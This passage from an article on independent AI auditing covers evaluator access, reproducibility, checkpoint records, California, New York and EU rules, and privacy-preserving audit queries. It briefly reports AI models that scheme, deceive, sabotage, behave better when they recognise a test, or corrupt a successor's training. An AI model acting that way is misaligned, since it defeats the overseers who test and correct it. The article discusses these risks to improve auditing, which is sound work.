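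Critics consider these terms too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce rejected that description of its own pilot in its announcement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

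The rule about conversations helps reproducibility because it pushes Apollo to find a document, transcript or test that supports what an employee said, and a second team could examine that evidence long after the employee had left. But it also means that some true and important information may never appear in a report, because nobody wrote it down.

### Could a second team repeat the work?

Outsiders generally could not repeat these assessments, because they would need the same models and internal records. That alone is acceptable, since an audit can be reproducible without being public, but none of the announced arrangements clearly guarantees a second auditor the same access. The pilots are also short, so a new team arriving a year later would depend on OpenAI having kept the checkpoints, transcripts and test software.

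Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, as EconoTimes reported. She also said that an agent's performance depends on the software around the model, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A second team repeating a test with the right checkpoint but newer agent software could easily mistake the software's effect for a change in the model.

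The evaluator's identity may also affect the results. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce describes an experiment that kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI laboratories. Older models' reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. If the first evaluators work through staff accounts and a second team uses ordinary ones, differences between their results could come from this effect. Both teams should record all the user information available to the model.

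### Matching a system card to a model

Most people will never see an evaluator's full report and will rely on the system card, the document a company publishes about a new model and its tests. At a minimum, the card should identify which version the testers used. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Results from the two can differ, and even a launch candidate may change before release.

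A more recent example is the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its contribution as tests for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, with comparisons to recent OpenAI models and to checkpoints from before the release. A description like this can be set against the five audit questions:

| Question | What the description contributes | What a second team would need |
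|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model's public name | Hashes of the tested and released weights |
| History | The existence of earlier checkpoints | Their order, and the training between them |
| Change | A comparison across versions | The same tests and settings for every version |
| Internals | Nothing, as these are tests of behaviour | Activations, or weights to regenerate them |
| Repetition | The kinds of behaviour tested | Prompts, agent software, scoring rules and logs |

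The comparison with earlier checkpoints is valuable because it shows whether deception became more or less common during development. But if the released version was fine-tuned again after the tests, the comparison would not include the model that people use. A hash printed beside each set of results would identify the version tested in one line, without revealing how the model works.

### What the law requires

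California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. The report adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

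SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on new frontier models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but they must keep the redacted information for five years. This requirement covers only the redacted information, not the checkpoints, prompts and transcripts behind the documents, so a company that writes a vaguer report has less to keep. The act does not give outside auditors a right to see the redacted information.

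New York's legislature initially went further. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and appear to have removed the requirement to record tests in that much detail.

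The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories keep documentation about each model, including descriptions of its safety evaluations, for ten years after its release. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation. Under the code, evaluations of the most capable models should be reproducible, and companies should give the office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show the office what a test looks like, but if a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, there is only about a 5% chance that the samples include one. To have a good chance of seeing one, the office would need to use its right to request more.

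The European code comes closest to requiring a test that somebody else could repeat, but neither it nor SB 53 explicitly requires a company to keep the checkpoint it tested. If the company deletes that checkpoint, other people can run the test only on a different model, even if they have a perfect description of the test.

### The case for seeing more than the final model

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Companies often use models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious damage before then, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on procedures that cannot be checked by testing the weights, such as whether monitors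 cover every internal use of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, so evaluators need evidence from ordinary use.

If this argument is right, the restriction on Transluce's report may keep important findings from the public. Apollo expects some of the worst problems in internal-only models, and the Transluce team can study at least one such model but cannot publish what it finds there.

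Ziosi and colleagues want AI laws that produce better evidence for later decisions, because responding too early could lock in ineffective rules and waiting could leave people exposed. They argue that California needs stronger outside assessment and enough information about serious incidents. A state that receives only a company's summary of an incident cannot verify much.

Access alone does not produce a finding that others can check, a distinction made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. An accountant can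 compare a company's books with an accepted standard, but an evaluator who reads 10,000 transcripts and judges the model "probably safe" has no such standard. Nobody else can help develop one if the evidence is secret.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. Above all, he wants auditors to have access to people. Good databases would weaken his objection about documents, since an auditor can query a million records without reading them. Auditors would still need access to people, because an engineer may be the only person who knows that a table is incomplete or that a column's meaning has changed.

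### Theft, independence and cost

Giving evaluators more access can mean more copies of valuable files, and attackers target evaluators too. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that they obtained no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near-misses. The incidents would have been far more serious if those systems had held a frontier laboratory's weights.

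Both companies' arrangements reduce this risk by having the evaluators work on site with the laboratory's equipment, so the weights need not leave. The disadvantage is that evaluators may grow too close to the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo fears that evaluators who join the staff for drinks on Fridays will find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators and having a second team repeat part of the work without knowing the first team's conclusions would both help.

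The cost of storage is a weaker objection. By the earlier estimate, 200 full training states of a model with a trillion weights take up 2,400 TB. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them for five years would cost about $2.9 million. The smaller archive, with ten full states and the other checkpoints stored as deltas, would cost about $380,000. The example run of 90 days on 20,000 GPUs would cost about $86 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Skilled people may be scarcer than storage. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

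Records that exist only for auditors can become a formality. If engineers have to fill in a form after each training run, they will learn which answers cause no trouble. It is harder to tailor records that the training program writes automatically and the engineers use themselves. Auditors can also make rehearsed answers less useful by choosing their questions after the company has sealed the records.

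### Releasing only the results

A laboratory could keep its records on its own servers and let auditors send in queries, much as NNsight lets researchers run programs on models that someone else hosts. Only the results would leave the servers. If the laboratory limited results to 100 MB per day, an intruder using an auditor's account would need about 55 years to copy out a trillion-weight model's 2 TB of weights.

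Such a limit protects large files, but a training technique worth millions of dollars might fit in a single sentence, so a person would still have to review some results before release. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show that this kind of review can remove most of the useful evidence.

Numerical results can expose users as well. Suppose an auditor asks how many customer accounts discussed making a nerve agent and gets the answer 41. The auditor then asks the same question about every account except one, and gets 40. The two answers reveal what the owner of that account discussed, although the auditor never saw a conversation. *Differential privacy*, a standard defence, adds random noise to each count:

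published count = true count + noise

Noise values further from zero are less likely, and a number ε sets how quickly their likelihood falls. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accuracy. For counts of accounts, the usual method gives the noise a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε is 0.5. Noise of that size hardly matters when the true count is 4,000, but it would hide the fact that two accounts did something dangerous. Evaluators looking for rare events would therefore still have to examine individual records inside the laboratory.

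If the system added new noise each time it answered a query, two auditors would get different answers to the same query, and anyone who repeated it often enough could average out the noise. The system should therefore save its first answer and return it whenever anyone repeats the query on the same data.

When a finding rests on secret evidence, the laboratory could keep the exact query, a hash of the data and the answer without noise. A second auditor could then rerun the query on site and publish only whether the two answers agreed, which would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. If they did agree, readers would know that the evidence exists and that two teams computed the same result from it, but would still have to rely on the auditors' judgement of what it meant.
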